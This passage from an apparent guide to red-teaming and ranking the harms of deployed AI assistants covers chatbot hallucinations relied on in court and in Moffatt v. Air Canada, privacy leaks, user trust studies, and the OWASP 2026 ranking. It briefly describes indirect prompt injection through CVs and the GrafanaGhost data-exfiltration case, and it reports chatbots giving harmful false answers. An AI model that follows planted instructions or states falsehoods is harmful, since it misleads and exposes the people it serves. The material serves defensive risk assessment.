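The best-known case of a customer relying on a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for travel after a death in the family.

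The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee said anything about applying afterwards. Moffatt then bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt first applied for a refund on November 17, well within the 90 days.

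After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. That list includes three of the four steps in the chain, almost word for word.

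Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. The tribunal said Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A third defence relied on contract terms but failed because the airline never produced them.

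The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02 in Canadian dollars. (The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both against Moffatt. Its own figures give damages of $670.88.)

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the wrong answer may not have come from a language model. This didn't affect the outcome, because the tribunal asked only whether the airline had taken reasonable care to be accurate. A small-claims decision in one province does not settle the law elsewhere. An airline can easily afford $812, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, and most of them will never bring a claim.

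Staff identified the error only after Moffatt had bought both tickets and flown, which was too late to help. A team should therefore ask when someone would notice a mistake, as well as whether anyone would.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the largest public record of people relying on hallucinations, partly because judges explain their decisions in writing. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since kept a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database also includes a few decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

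The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes both confirmed and suspected cases, reached 100 that month.

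The count has therefore tripled in under ten months, but that doesn't mean the tools have become less accurate. More people are using them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained invented cases that went unnoticed.

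Vaquill broke down the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves account for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. A professional sanction followed in 116 of the lawyers' cases, or about one in five. In 158 cases the lawyer had to pay something, and the median was $3,000. (That includes orders to pay the other side's legal fees as well as fines.)

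The same kind of mistake can cost a lawyer almost nothing or a great deal:

| Case | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mercante v. Tarzia*, October 2026 | A lawyer cited an invented case and withdrew it when the other side objected | A rule violation but no sanction |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | Lawyers did not disclose their use of AI when they corrected their filing | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
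| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, February and October 2026 | A lawyer filed invented cases three times, twice after the court had challenged him | The client lost the case by default; the lawyer owes $38,877.59 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, December 2025 and March 2026 | Lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them | $110,204.38 |

According to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026), the judge in *Mercante* held that a sanction should go no further than needed to deter a repeat. Vaquill notes that several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest sooner. Much of the difference in consequences therefore arose after someone had caught the error, and an error rate would not measure it.

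In *Flycatcher* the client lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct. Unlike in the Air Canada case, the lawyers lost money because somebody caught the mistake. If nobody had, the other side might have lost because of a case that doesn't exist. When a team works through the chain, it should say whose loss it is counting.

### When a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

All of these false statements reached a person who could have checked them, but an agent can act on a false statement without anyone checking it first. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

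Suppose the company lets the HR assistant edit leave records, and an employee asks it to move her parental leave back by a month. The assistant looks up her record, but the connection fails and the search returns nothing. It treats the empty result as "no leave booked", so it makes a new booking and leaves the old one in place. Payroll stops her salary a month early, and she finds out on payday. The assistant acted on a false statement that nobody ever read, so in the formula, the probabilities of reliance and of no one catching the error both rise to nearly 1. The result then depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm the action does.

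A developer who reads a coding assistant's suggestion before installing a package may notice an unfamiliar name, but she doesn't get that chance if a coding agent installs packages itself. If the model invented the name, the package usually doesn't exist and the installation fails, which does little harm. But if an attacker has registered that name, the attacker's code runs.

False text can take effect without a proper check, as happened in a federal court in Mississippi. A law clerk used a generative AI tool on a draft order temporarily blocking the state's restrictions on teaching about diversity in public schools, and the court issued it. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited an appeal decision that does not exist, misidentified the parties, included invented passages of the legislation, and attributed sworn statements to nonexistent people.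 The court later said that the draft should never have entered the record and called the errors clerical. In October 2026 the appeals court disagreed, cancelled a later order in the case, and sent it to a different judge.

A person, rather than an agent, put the draft on the record, but the case resembles an agent's failure because the false text described the state of the case (who was suing, what the law said, who had testified) and became a binding order as soon as the court issued it. A judge normally catches a lawyer's invented citations, but this time the error was in the judge's own order. Charlotin also lists an arbitration award that a Québec court annulled in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

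For an agent, the team can restore a check between the answer and the action. The software could confirm the employee's existing bookings with the leave system before it changes anything, and treat a failed search as an error instead of an empty result. It could also show her both bookings and ask her to approve the change. Checking the leave system is better for catching mistakes about records, because the system has a record of what she has booked, whereas she may tire of confirming changes.

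### What disclaimers, citations and human review can change

OWASP's advice on misinformation includes warning users, encouraging them to check answers elsewhere, and having people review important output, but it does not say how well any of these works. The court cases provide some evidence, but they are a biased sample because no database includes the lawyers who read a warning, looked up a made-up case and deleted it before filing.

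A disclaimer is meant to reduce reliance, the second step. It works only if people don't already know about the risk, or if the reminder changes what they do. In *Flycatcher*, the court found that the lawyer knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that his cited cases had no basis in law. It also found he was aware that his way of using AI would very probably produce faulty citations, so a disclaimer would have given him no new information. Some courts also require lawyers to certify that a person has checked every citation. According to a court's account on the news site Spill, one lawyer falsely signed such a certificate and filed invented cases.

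A disclaimer on the benefits assistant might help more, because its users know less about the risk. But following it would mean checking a rule they had come to the assistant to find out. *Moffatt* also doesn't settle whether a clear warning would have protected Air Canada, since the tribunal considered only a link, not a warning.

Citations are meant to help with the third step by making errors easier to catch. But the Air Canada chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and Moffatt still relied on the answer. A link can even make people more likely to rely on an answer, because it makes the answer look as if someone has already checked it. In court filings, the model has often invented the citation itself, and products built on real legal databases have not stopped this. Charlotin's entries for two days in April 2026 include fines of $1,001 and $2,500 for lawyers who had used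 CoCounsel and a LexisNexis product.

How much a citation helps depends on the kind of error. Charlotin distinguishes invented cases, false quotations, and real cases that a filing misrepresents. Software can detect an invented case by searching for it in court records, and Hicks describes free tools that do so. Software can also detect a false quotation if it has the text of the decision. But someone has to read and understand the decision to see that it doesn't support the argument. The benefits assistant can make the same three kinds of error. A program can verify that a linked page exists and contains the quoted income limit, but it will struggle to tell whether that limit applies to a widow with two children.

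Human review also works on the third step if the reviewer checks the AI's output against another source. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. In *Mercante*, the other side noticed that the filings looked AI-generated and found the invented case. This is the best evidence in these cases that people can catch hallucinations, but the opponent had every reason to look for mistakes and could search a public record of every real decision. The benefits assistant has no opponent, though the agency could pay staff to check a sample of its answers against the current rules. That would find recurring errors, but too late for the first claimants who received them.

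The fourth step gets less attention, although an organisation may have more control over it than over the model. Air Canada could have paid Moffatt the refund its chatbot had described, and then corrected the chatbot. The agency could accept a late application from anyone the assistant gave the wrong deadline. The claimant would need proof of what the assistant told her, such as the screenshot Moffatt had. If the agency keeps that proof, it goes against the privacy advice to delete conversations early. A simple solution is to let claimants download a copy of the conversation, so that they have the evidence and the agency does not have to store their details.

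## Identify who uses the system and who else it can harm

Suppose a claimant asks the benefits assistant whether her housing payment will change because her brother has moved in, and mentions that he works for cash. Her brother has never used the assistant, but it now holds a private fact about him, and its answer may affect him too. A list of users would leave him out, so the team needs to list everyone the system can affect. Most of them fall into four groups.

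| Group | Examples | Harm they can cause | Harm they can suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users entitled to everything the answer draws on | Priya, who runs payroll; claimants reading public rules | Passing on private facts or false answers | Losses from relying on a false answer |
| Users with different permissions | Dana and Tom, who may each read files the other may not | Obtaining a colleague's private facts, often by accident | False answers; exposure of their own files |
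| Outsiders who can place text where the system reads it | A job applicant whose CV goes into the company's files | Disclosure or false answers, through indirect prompt injection | Exposure of whatever they sent in |
| People the system talks about | A former employee named in a disciplinary letter; the claimant's brother | None, since they never use it | Disclosure; false statements about them |

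One person can belong to several groups. Dana is an entitled user when she asks about the leave policy, and she is the person under discussion when Tom asks why she is away.

The outsiders are easy to overlook because an access list shows who may read a file but not who can add to it. The company invites job applicants to send documents, and any applicant could hide an instruction in a CV. Outsiders pose less risk to the benefits assistant while only agency staff can edit the pages it uses. The risk would increase if the agency let the assistant search a public forum where claimants answer each other's questions.

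### Why a true sentence can be a breach

Dana's doctor may properly write "Dana is off work with depression" to Priya, who needs the information to arrange sick pay. If the HR assistant shows Tom the same sentence, it breaches Dana's privacy.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the standard account of this difference in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that every setting has norms about information, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Some norms cover which facts are appropriate to reveal in the setting. Others cover who may pass a fact to whom, and on what terms. A patient tells her doctor about her symptoms and expects the doctor to keep them confidential, but she doesn't expect to hear about the doctor's symptoms in return. Friends usually expect to share both ways.

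In later work Nissenbaum described an information flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves. A tester can keep the sentence about Dana fixed and change the sender, the recipient or the terms. For example, Priya may read the sentence to arrange sick pay, but she probably shouldn't get it in reply to a question about who deserves a promotion, even though her file permissions are the same.

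People disagree about norms, and some norms are bad, which is a difficulty for the theory. A company may treat salaries as secret while its staff think the secrecy hides unequal pay. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the established practice but lets a new one override it if the new one better serves the values at stake. A red team can't settle that argument, so it needs the company to write down who may learn what, and for which purpose, before it can count anything as a leak.

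### Answers that change with the asker's role

Tom does have a legitimate reason to ask about Dana, because he has to plan his team's work. The assistant could tell him that she is away until Monday without saying why. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) trained models to give this kind of partial answer, which they call graduated disclosure. They argue that permissions on whole documents are too crude, because one document often mixes facts a reader is allowed to know with facts he isn't.

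The researchers invented company records with eight layers of sensitivity, from public information to board decisions, and defined four roles: intern, analyst, manager and executive. They also adapted clinical notes, with six layers and three roles. The model saw the whole record and the asker's role. During training, a second language model scored its answers, rewarding the amount and kind of detail that suited the role and penalizing each forbidden fact, even if it was reworded or rounded.

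To evaluate an answer, the researchers marked it as correct or not and as leaking or not, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

appropriate disclosure = correct × (1 − leaked)

An answer therefore scores 1 only if it is correct and leaks nothing. The correctness mark matters because a model could avoid every leak by refusing every question. These are the leak rates across three small open models:

| Method | Company records | Clinical notes |
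|---|---|---|
| Stating the disclosure policy in the instructions | 43–49% | 45–58% |
| Training the model to decide whether to answer at all | 57–63% | 50–54% |
| Training for graduated disclosure | 6–17% | 10–38% |

On the company records, the best trained model gave correct, leak-free answers 90 per cent of the time. Its answers to interns averaged 98 words and contained almost no figures, while its answers to executives averaged 376 words and about 14 figures.

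This is a large improvement, but a 6 per cent leak rate would still be unacceptable for salary reviews. The method also leaves the forbidden facts in the model's input, and Srivastav and colleagues did not try to defend against prompt injection. On the clinical notes, 72 per cent of the best model's remaining leaks were approximations, which the researchers treat as less severe. An approximate salary can still do harm.

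The roles in the experiment are also simpler than those in the HR example. Each role could see everything the role below it could. Tom and Dana can each read a file that the other can't, so neither ranks above the other. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test roles like these. The company could help Tom more safely by keeping return dates in a separate calendar that managers can read and by blocking the note itself before the search. Graduated answers would then be a second layer of protection for documents that the company can't split.

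### Who believes a wrong answer

How much people rely on an answer also depends on who they are, and much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviews 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Language models chose correctly in 58 to 76 per cent of cases and lay people in 47 to 62 per cent, so one might expect lay people to do better with a model's help.

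In a randomised trial, ChatGPT's advice did not make people more accurate at judging what care a patient needed. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, recruited 600 people in Germany without professional medical training. Each read a real patient's description of their symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the problem at home. Half then saw advice from ChatGPT and half saw advice from Ada, an app made for assessing symptoms, and everyone chose again. Accuracy in the ChatGPT group was 54.8 per cent before the advice and 54.2 per cent after it. In the Ada group it rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent.

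The Ada result shows that people would change their minds because of software. The unchanged average for ChatGPT is harder to interpret, because people may have ignored the advice, or good and bad changes may have cancelled out. Kopka and colleagues ran the trial in March 2024, and today's models may give better advice. Participants read a ready-made answer about somebody else's symptoms and could not ask follow-up questions. Even so, a team that measured only ChatGPT's accuracy would have missed that its advice made no difference to people's decisions on average.

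Users often fail to spot bad advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. The researchers judged five of the answers inaccurate, though no clinician checked their judgement. Between 11 and 36 per cent of participants thought each of those five was accurate.

People may not learn to distrust a consistently wrong AI assistant unless they find out the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants questions about physics, probability and logic, then had them discuss five of the questions with a chatbot told to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right chatbot persuaded them 67 per cent of the time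 and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the right one did no better, at 38 per cent.

Feedback probably also matters when a chatbot makes occasional mistakes rather than deliberately arguing for a falsehood. An employee who gets a wrong answer about her leave balance may discover the error on her next payslip, but a claimant who is wrongly told she is ineligible may never discover it, and would then have no reason to trust the assistant less next time.

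**Expertise.** Knowing about the subject and knowing about AI protect users in different ways. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people on AI and health information. Among those who saw only a standard disclaimer, people with a poorer understanding of language models trusted them more and were more confident that they could judge when to rely on them. Detailed warnings about specific risks reduced trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on the model. The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted differently.

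People who use AI often may still miss its errors. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, gave 338 students and then 563 online workers a hospital's discharge instructions next to an AI-written version. Some AI versions were faithful, and others had deliberate errors in three places. People who described themselves as habitually dependent on AI were less sensitive to the errors, even with the original beside them. Bolding key passages did not help. Participants reported their own dependence, so some other trait could explain the link, but the result is a reason to test with regular users as well as newcomers.

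**Age.** Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between trust and either age or health literacy. However, they recruited people aged 18 to 65, and only six of the 115 said they were not confident about understanding health information. The study therefore provides little evidence about pensioners who struggle with official letters, who are among the people the benefits agency should worry about most.

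**A distressed person** may have less time and energy to check an answer, as may have been true of Moffatt, who booked a flight on the day of a grandmother's death. The person's state of mind can also change the answer. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, OpenAI's health chatbot was more likely to suggest less urgent care when users, or friends or family they mentioned, played down the users' symptoms.

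**Language.** A participant in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* asked a model whether prolonged phone use would affect his eyesight. It told him harshly in English that he would ruin his vision, but in Chinese it told him not to worry and to use his phone freely. A claimant who reads only Chinese would see only the reassuring answer, and if the agency publishes its rules only in English, she can't check the answer against them. Language can therefore affect both how often the assistant is wrong and how often someone catches the error.

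### Why red teams test for a generic user

The same study explains why so much testing ignores these differences. The researchers interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people the researchers invited from industry took part.

Twenty of the participants treated red teaming as a search through all the text that someone could type into a model. They judged the search by how many attacks succeeded and how much of that text it covered, and neither measure depends on who is asking. Ten reused existing collections, which used other people's definitions of harm. When participants made their own choices about harm, they rarely consulted the people affected. One concentrated on illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another collected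 prompts about stigma and kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US.

They had no particular population in mind by the time they judged the answers. Most had no criteria for choosing human judges, and one said his judges had graduate degrees and good English. Such judges might easily miss an answer that would confuse a claimant who has neither a graduate degree nor good English. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

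The researchers recruited most participants through public datasets, so the interviews may not represent teams inside companies, who can talk to their own users. But a company that downloads one of these datasets also takes on its assumptions. The agency could correct for this by asking its helpline staff which claimants most often misunderstand the rules and what they get wrong.

### False statements about real people

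When an assistant invents something about a real person, a reader may believe it, and the person described may be harmed. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, which would have made the story more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly.

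In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority on Holmen's behalf. The complaint relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway and requires personal data to be accurate. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer about him, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model. It also argued that a disclaimer about possible mistakes does not remove the duty to be accurate.

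Under noyb's theory, a false statement can break the law even if nobody believes it, but in defamation law the reader's belief matters. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it and never published it. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the statement as fact, and partly because Walters had suffered no damage.

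The HR assistant is more dangerous in this respect than ChatGPT was for Walters. A manager choosing whom to promote knows that the assistant can search real personnel files, so he has good reason to believe a disciplinary warning it mentions. If the assistant has mixed up two employees with the same surname, the one without the warning loses the promotion and never learns why. A permission check does not prevent this, because the manager may be entitled to read both files. The team should test questions about people with similar names and people with no record at all.

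### When another harm matters more

For some users, the main harm is neither disclosure nor hallucination. A reply to a person in crisis may be accurate and reveal nothing private, yet fail to direct her to help. TechTarget reports that ChatGPT Health did not always refer users with suicidal thoughts to the US crisis line, although its developers had programmed it to. It was less likely to refer users who described a specific plan than those who gave no details, the opposite of what a crisis service would want.

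*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which a chatbot recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear medical emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have treated at home. An average score could hide the difference between these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) therefore used the share of missed emergencies as its main measure.

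People act on such advice. In *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, a survey of 2,460 people, 11.6 per cent said they had put off or cancelled health care because of what an AI told them. The survey did not check whether they needed the care, so some of them may have made the right decision. Warnings may not keep vulnerable users away. Zhou and colleagues found that people still preferred a language model to a search engine for emotional companionship after reading about its risks.

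Some people who use the benefits assistant are about to lose their homes, and they may tell it about a crisis even though it is not a crisis service. If a claimant writes that she can't go on in one conversation out of 20,000, an assistant with 100,000 conversations a month will receive five such messages a month (both numbers are invented). The agency's published pages about housing payments wouldn't help her, so the agency should decide in advance what the assistant will tell her and whether it will alert a member of staff. An alert would show her message to someone she did not choose to tell, so the agency also has to decide who that may be and explain this to claimants before they start typing.

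## Check the record of past incidents

Even after a team has mapped its system and listed the people the system can harm, it is still relying on its own imagination to predict failures. Records of failures elsewhere can reveal ones nobody on the team had thought of, or show that a failure the team considered far-fetched keeps happening. They are much less useful for estimating how often a failure will occur in the team's own system.

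The 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications is a good place to start, because it is the first edition to use incident data.

### How OWASP made its 2026 ranking

Practitioners' votes alone decided the earlier rankings. For the new one, the project collected 7,714 incidents and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the security company ReversingLabs that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and that software sorted them. The 1,075 incidents that lacked enough detail, about one in seven, may well differ from the rest, because a company that has leaked its customers' data has good reason to publish little about it.

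The votes count for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads' reason, which is that one noisy year of data should not overrule the people who do the work. This is the resulting order:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
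| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The system has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software component from elsewhere is faulty or malicious |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training data or stored documents |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up huge bills or stop the service |
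| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People or software act on false or unsupported output |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users discover text meant only for the model |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search behind retrieval returns or reveals the wrong material |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the votes and the incident record matched closely on disclosure. In an OWASP press release (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says the match was clearest on excessive agency. The widest gap was on misinformation, which came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. Prompt injection won the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

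The agreement on disclosure between the practitioners' votes and the recorded incidents is reassuring, but the two are not fully independent evidence, because practitioners read about many of the same public breaches that the databases record.

The choice of weights also matters a great deal. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each risk's two ranks, with a lower score meaning a higher place. The ranks below are invented but fit OWASP's description:

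| Risk | Rank in votes | Rank in incidents | Score with votes at 75% | Score with votes at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 11 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

Swapping the weights puts misinformation well ahead of prompt injection. Disclosure ranks high under either weighting. Averaging the ranks puts it ahead of prompt injection even at OWASP's own weights, but OWASP put injection first, so it probably averaged something else, such as scores. Because the vote counts three times as much as incidents, injection could then come first if its lead over disclosure in the vote were more than a third of the amount by which it trailed on incidents.

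### Why there are so few prompt injection incidents

OWASP's explanation is that strong defences keep successful attacks out of the record, which it calls a "defense effect". Invicti considers this the main reason injection kept first place.

Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, notes that Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and suggests reading his comments with both roles in mind. The explanation suits companies that sell defences, but it could still be correct.

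If good defences explain the low count of successful attacks, a team with equally good defences can expect few too. It would be a mistake for a team to do without those defences because the count is low.

However, companies also spend heavily on preventing data leaks, and disclosure still ranks high among incidents. OWASP therefore needs to explain why defences would keep injection out of the incident databases but not disclosure. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. Defences outside the model might compensate, but Invicti describes injections hidden in images, audio and video as mostly undefended, and undefended attacks should cause some incidents.

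Some of the missing incidents may be in the databases under other headings. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a three-ring diagram from OWASP's document, with prompt injection in the outer ring, among the ways into a system, and disclosure and misinformation at the centre, among the final impacts. An attack can start in the outer ring and finish at the centre, so whoever classifies it may have to choose one heading. Claw Times reports an example from OWASP's review of exploits in early 2026. In the GrafanaGhost case, indirect prompt injection opened a way to get data out through the AI features of Grafana, a program for monitoring computer systems. Someone could reasonably file that case under either injection or disclosure.

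It is also possible that attackers seldom bother with prompt injection, because stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws work well enough.

Better data could separate these explanations. If defences keep the count low, systems with weak defences should suffer many more successful injections than similar systems with strong ones, and the strong ones should have many serious failed attempts in their logs. If attackers rarely try, both groups should have few attempts and few successes. If the count is low because of the headings under which incidents are filed, rereading the disclosure incidents should show that many began with an injection. A successful red-team attack would not settle the question, because it doesn't show whether anyone is attempting the attack in practice.

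The headings seem to me at least as likely an explanation as the defences.

 OWASP's decision to keep prompt injection first is a sensible precaution, but it rests on practitioners' judgement and not on the incidents.

### From a failure to an entry in a database

A failure enters the count only if someone notices it, makes it public and files it under the right heading:

recorded incidents = systems in use × failures per system × P(noticed) × P(made public) × P(filed under this heading)

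A team wants to know the number of failures per system, but a ranking by incidents reflects all five terms.

Suppose that in one year assistants leak private data 1,000 times and give 200 harmful false answers (these numbers are invented too). If 2 per cent of the leaks and 20 per cent of the false answers become public, the record will contain 20 leaks and 40 false answers. The rates could plausibly differ like this because anyone can post a screenshot of a public chatbot's absurd answer, while people who see leaked data may keep quiet. But many false answers also go unreported, so the recorded ones are probably mostly errors that somebody was well placed to spot, such as invented cases in court filings.

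Breach-notification laws, by contrast, make data breaches harder to hide. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It has no similar deadline for reporting a false answer. However, regulators don't publish every notification.

A newer EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may change the counts again. As Constantin explains, since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty covers products, not the way a customer deploys them, so it could apply to a flaw in the search software the company bought for its HR assistant, but not to a folder of salary reviews the company left open. OWASP's list came out in August, before the duty began,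 so later editions may include more product flaws even if products become no more dangerous.

Disclosure incidents can fall under several headings, while false answers mostly fall under one, which helps misinformation place higher in the incident ranking. If an assistant's search returns one customer's documents to another, the incident could count as disclosure or as a vector and embedding weakness, which SC Media says can let attackers infer what is in other customers' documents. A password leaked from the hidden instructions could count as hidden context exposure instead.

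The sources also mix different kinds of events. Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, including flaws that researchers found before any attacker did, so an entry doesn't necessarily mean anyone was harmed. Databases of AI harms often draw on news reports and can include deepfakes and scams, in which the AI did what its user wanted. If OWASP's software sorted deliberate fakes under misinformation, they would raise the count even though they have no bearing on the benefits agency's assistant.

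Even a perfect count of incidents would have to be divided by the number of applications in use to show how likely an incident is. If a million public chatbots produce 300 incidents and 20,000 assistants with access to private files produce 60, the chatbots have five times as many incidents, but each assistant is ten times as likely to have one.

A count of incidents also doesn't measure their severity. Invicti imagines a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, so an engineer spends three hours looking for it. A database would count that as one incident, the same as a leak of every salary in a company. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* takes the ranking as evidence that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. That may be true, but a high count only shows that failures are common.

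### A second database with different gaps

GitHub, a site where developers share code, publishes advisories about security flaws in open-source software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* examined 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model components. The researchers sorted a sample of 100 by hand, using the headings from OWASP's 2025 list. Most of the flaws matched familiar types of coding error, and the researchers concluded that the advisories underrepresent prompt injection and supply-chain risks.

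Prompt injection is therefore scarce in this record as well, but that is only weak evidence that it is rare in practice. Advisories are written to get code fixed. If an attacker's prompt makes a model write a malicious command and a program runs it, the advisory will probably describe the program's failure to check the command, and whoever classifies the flaw may not take the prompt into account. OWASP also drew on public vulnerability databases, so some of the same flaws may appear in both datasets.

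False answers are even less likely to appear in an advisory. When the benefits assistant gives last year's income limit, there is no faulty software package for other developers to update. Charlotin's database of court decisions covers invented material but not leaks. A team's choice of database could therefore make either harm look like the bigger problem.

### What one deployment can take from a general ranking

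For the benefits agency, the most useful part of OWASP's work is probably the gap between the votes and the incident record on misinformation. The agency's red team may well be security specialists like the voters, and may underrate false answers for the same reasons. The gap is a good reason for the agency to consult benefits advisers before settling on a plan, but it doesn't justify the company moving testing away from its salary reviews, which the HR assistant can still open.

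The agency also shouldn't use the list's order, which puts disclosure second and false answers seventh, to decide which to address first. The ranking covers language-model applications in general, many of which hold far more private data than the benefits assistant. The Taiwanese blogger Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, draws a similar lesson from OWASP's diagram, in which defenders start at the centre. What to fix first therefore depends on which impact a particular system can least tolerate.

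According to project leads quoted by Help Net Security, the list is also limited to models used as components of an application, and a separate OWASP list covers agents. The company would need to consult both lists if it let the HR assistant send emails without an employee's approval.

Both organisations can also collect records that fit their own systems better. The company can review past requests for file permission fixes to find where private folders have been open to the wrong people. The agency can ask its helpline to note every caller who got a wrong answer from the assistant. The agency knows how many conversations the assistant has had, so it can turn those notes into a rate, though the rate will leave out people who got a wrong answer and never rang.

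## Rank the harms for the deployment

A leak rate or an error rate doesn't show which harm is worse until the team also knows how often people use the assistant and what each failure costs. Two formulas combine these figures:

yearly disclosure loss = opportunities × leak probability × loss per leak

yearly hallucination loss = answers × error rate × share relied on × share not caught × loss per error

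An opportunity is an exchange in which the assistant could reveal something to a person who has no right to it, such as a question about pay when the search can open salary reviews. An answer counts only if it states something a person could act on, which excludes greetings. The loss per error is the average loss across all false answers that someone relied on and nobody caught in time, including those that do no harm. If one in fifty of these false answers costs somebody $2,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average is $40.

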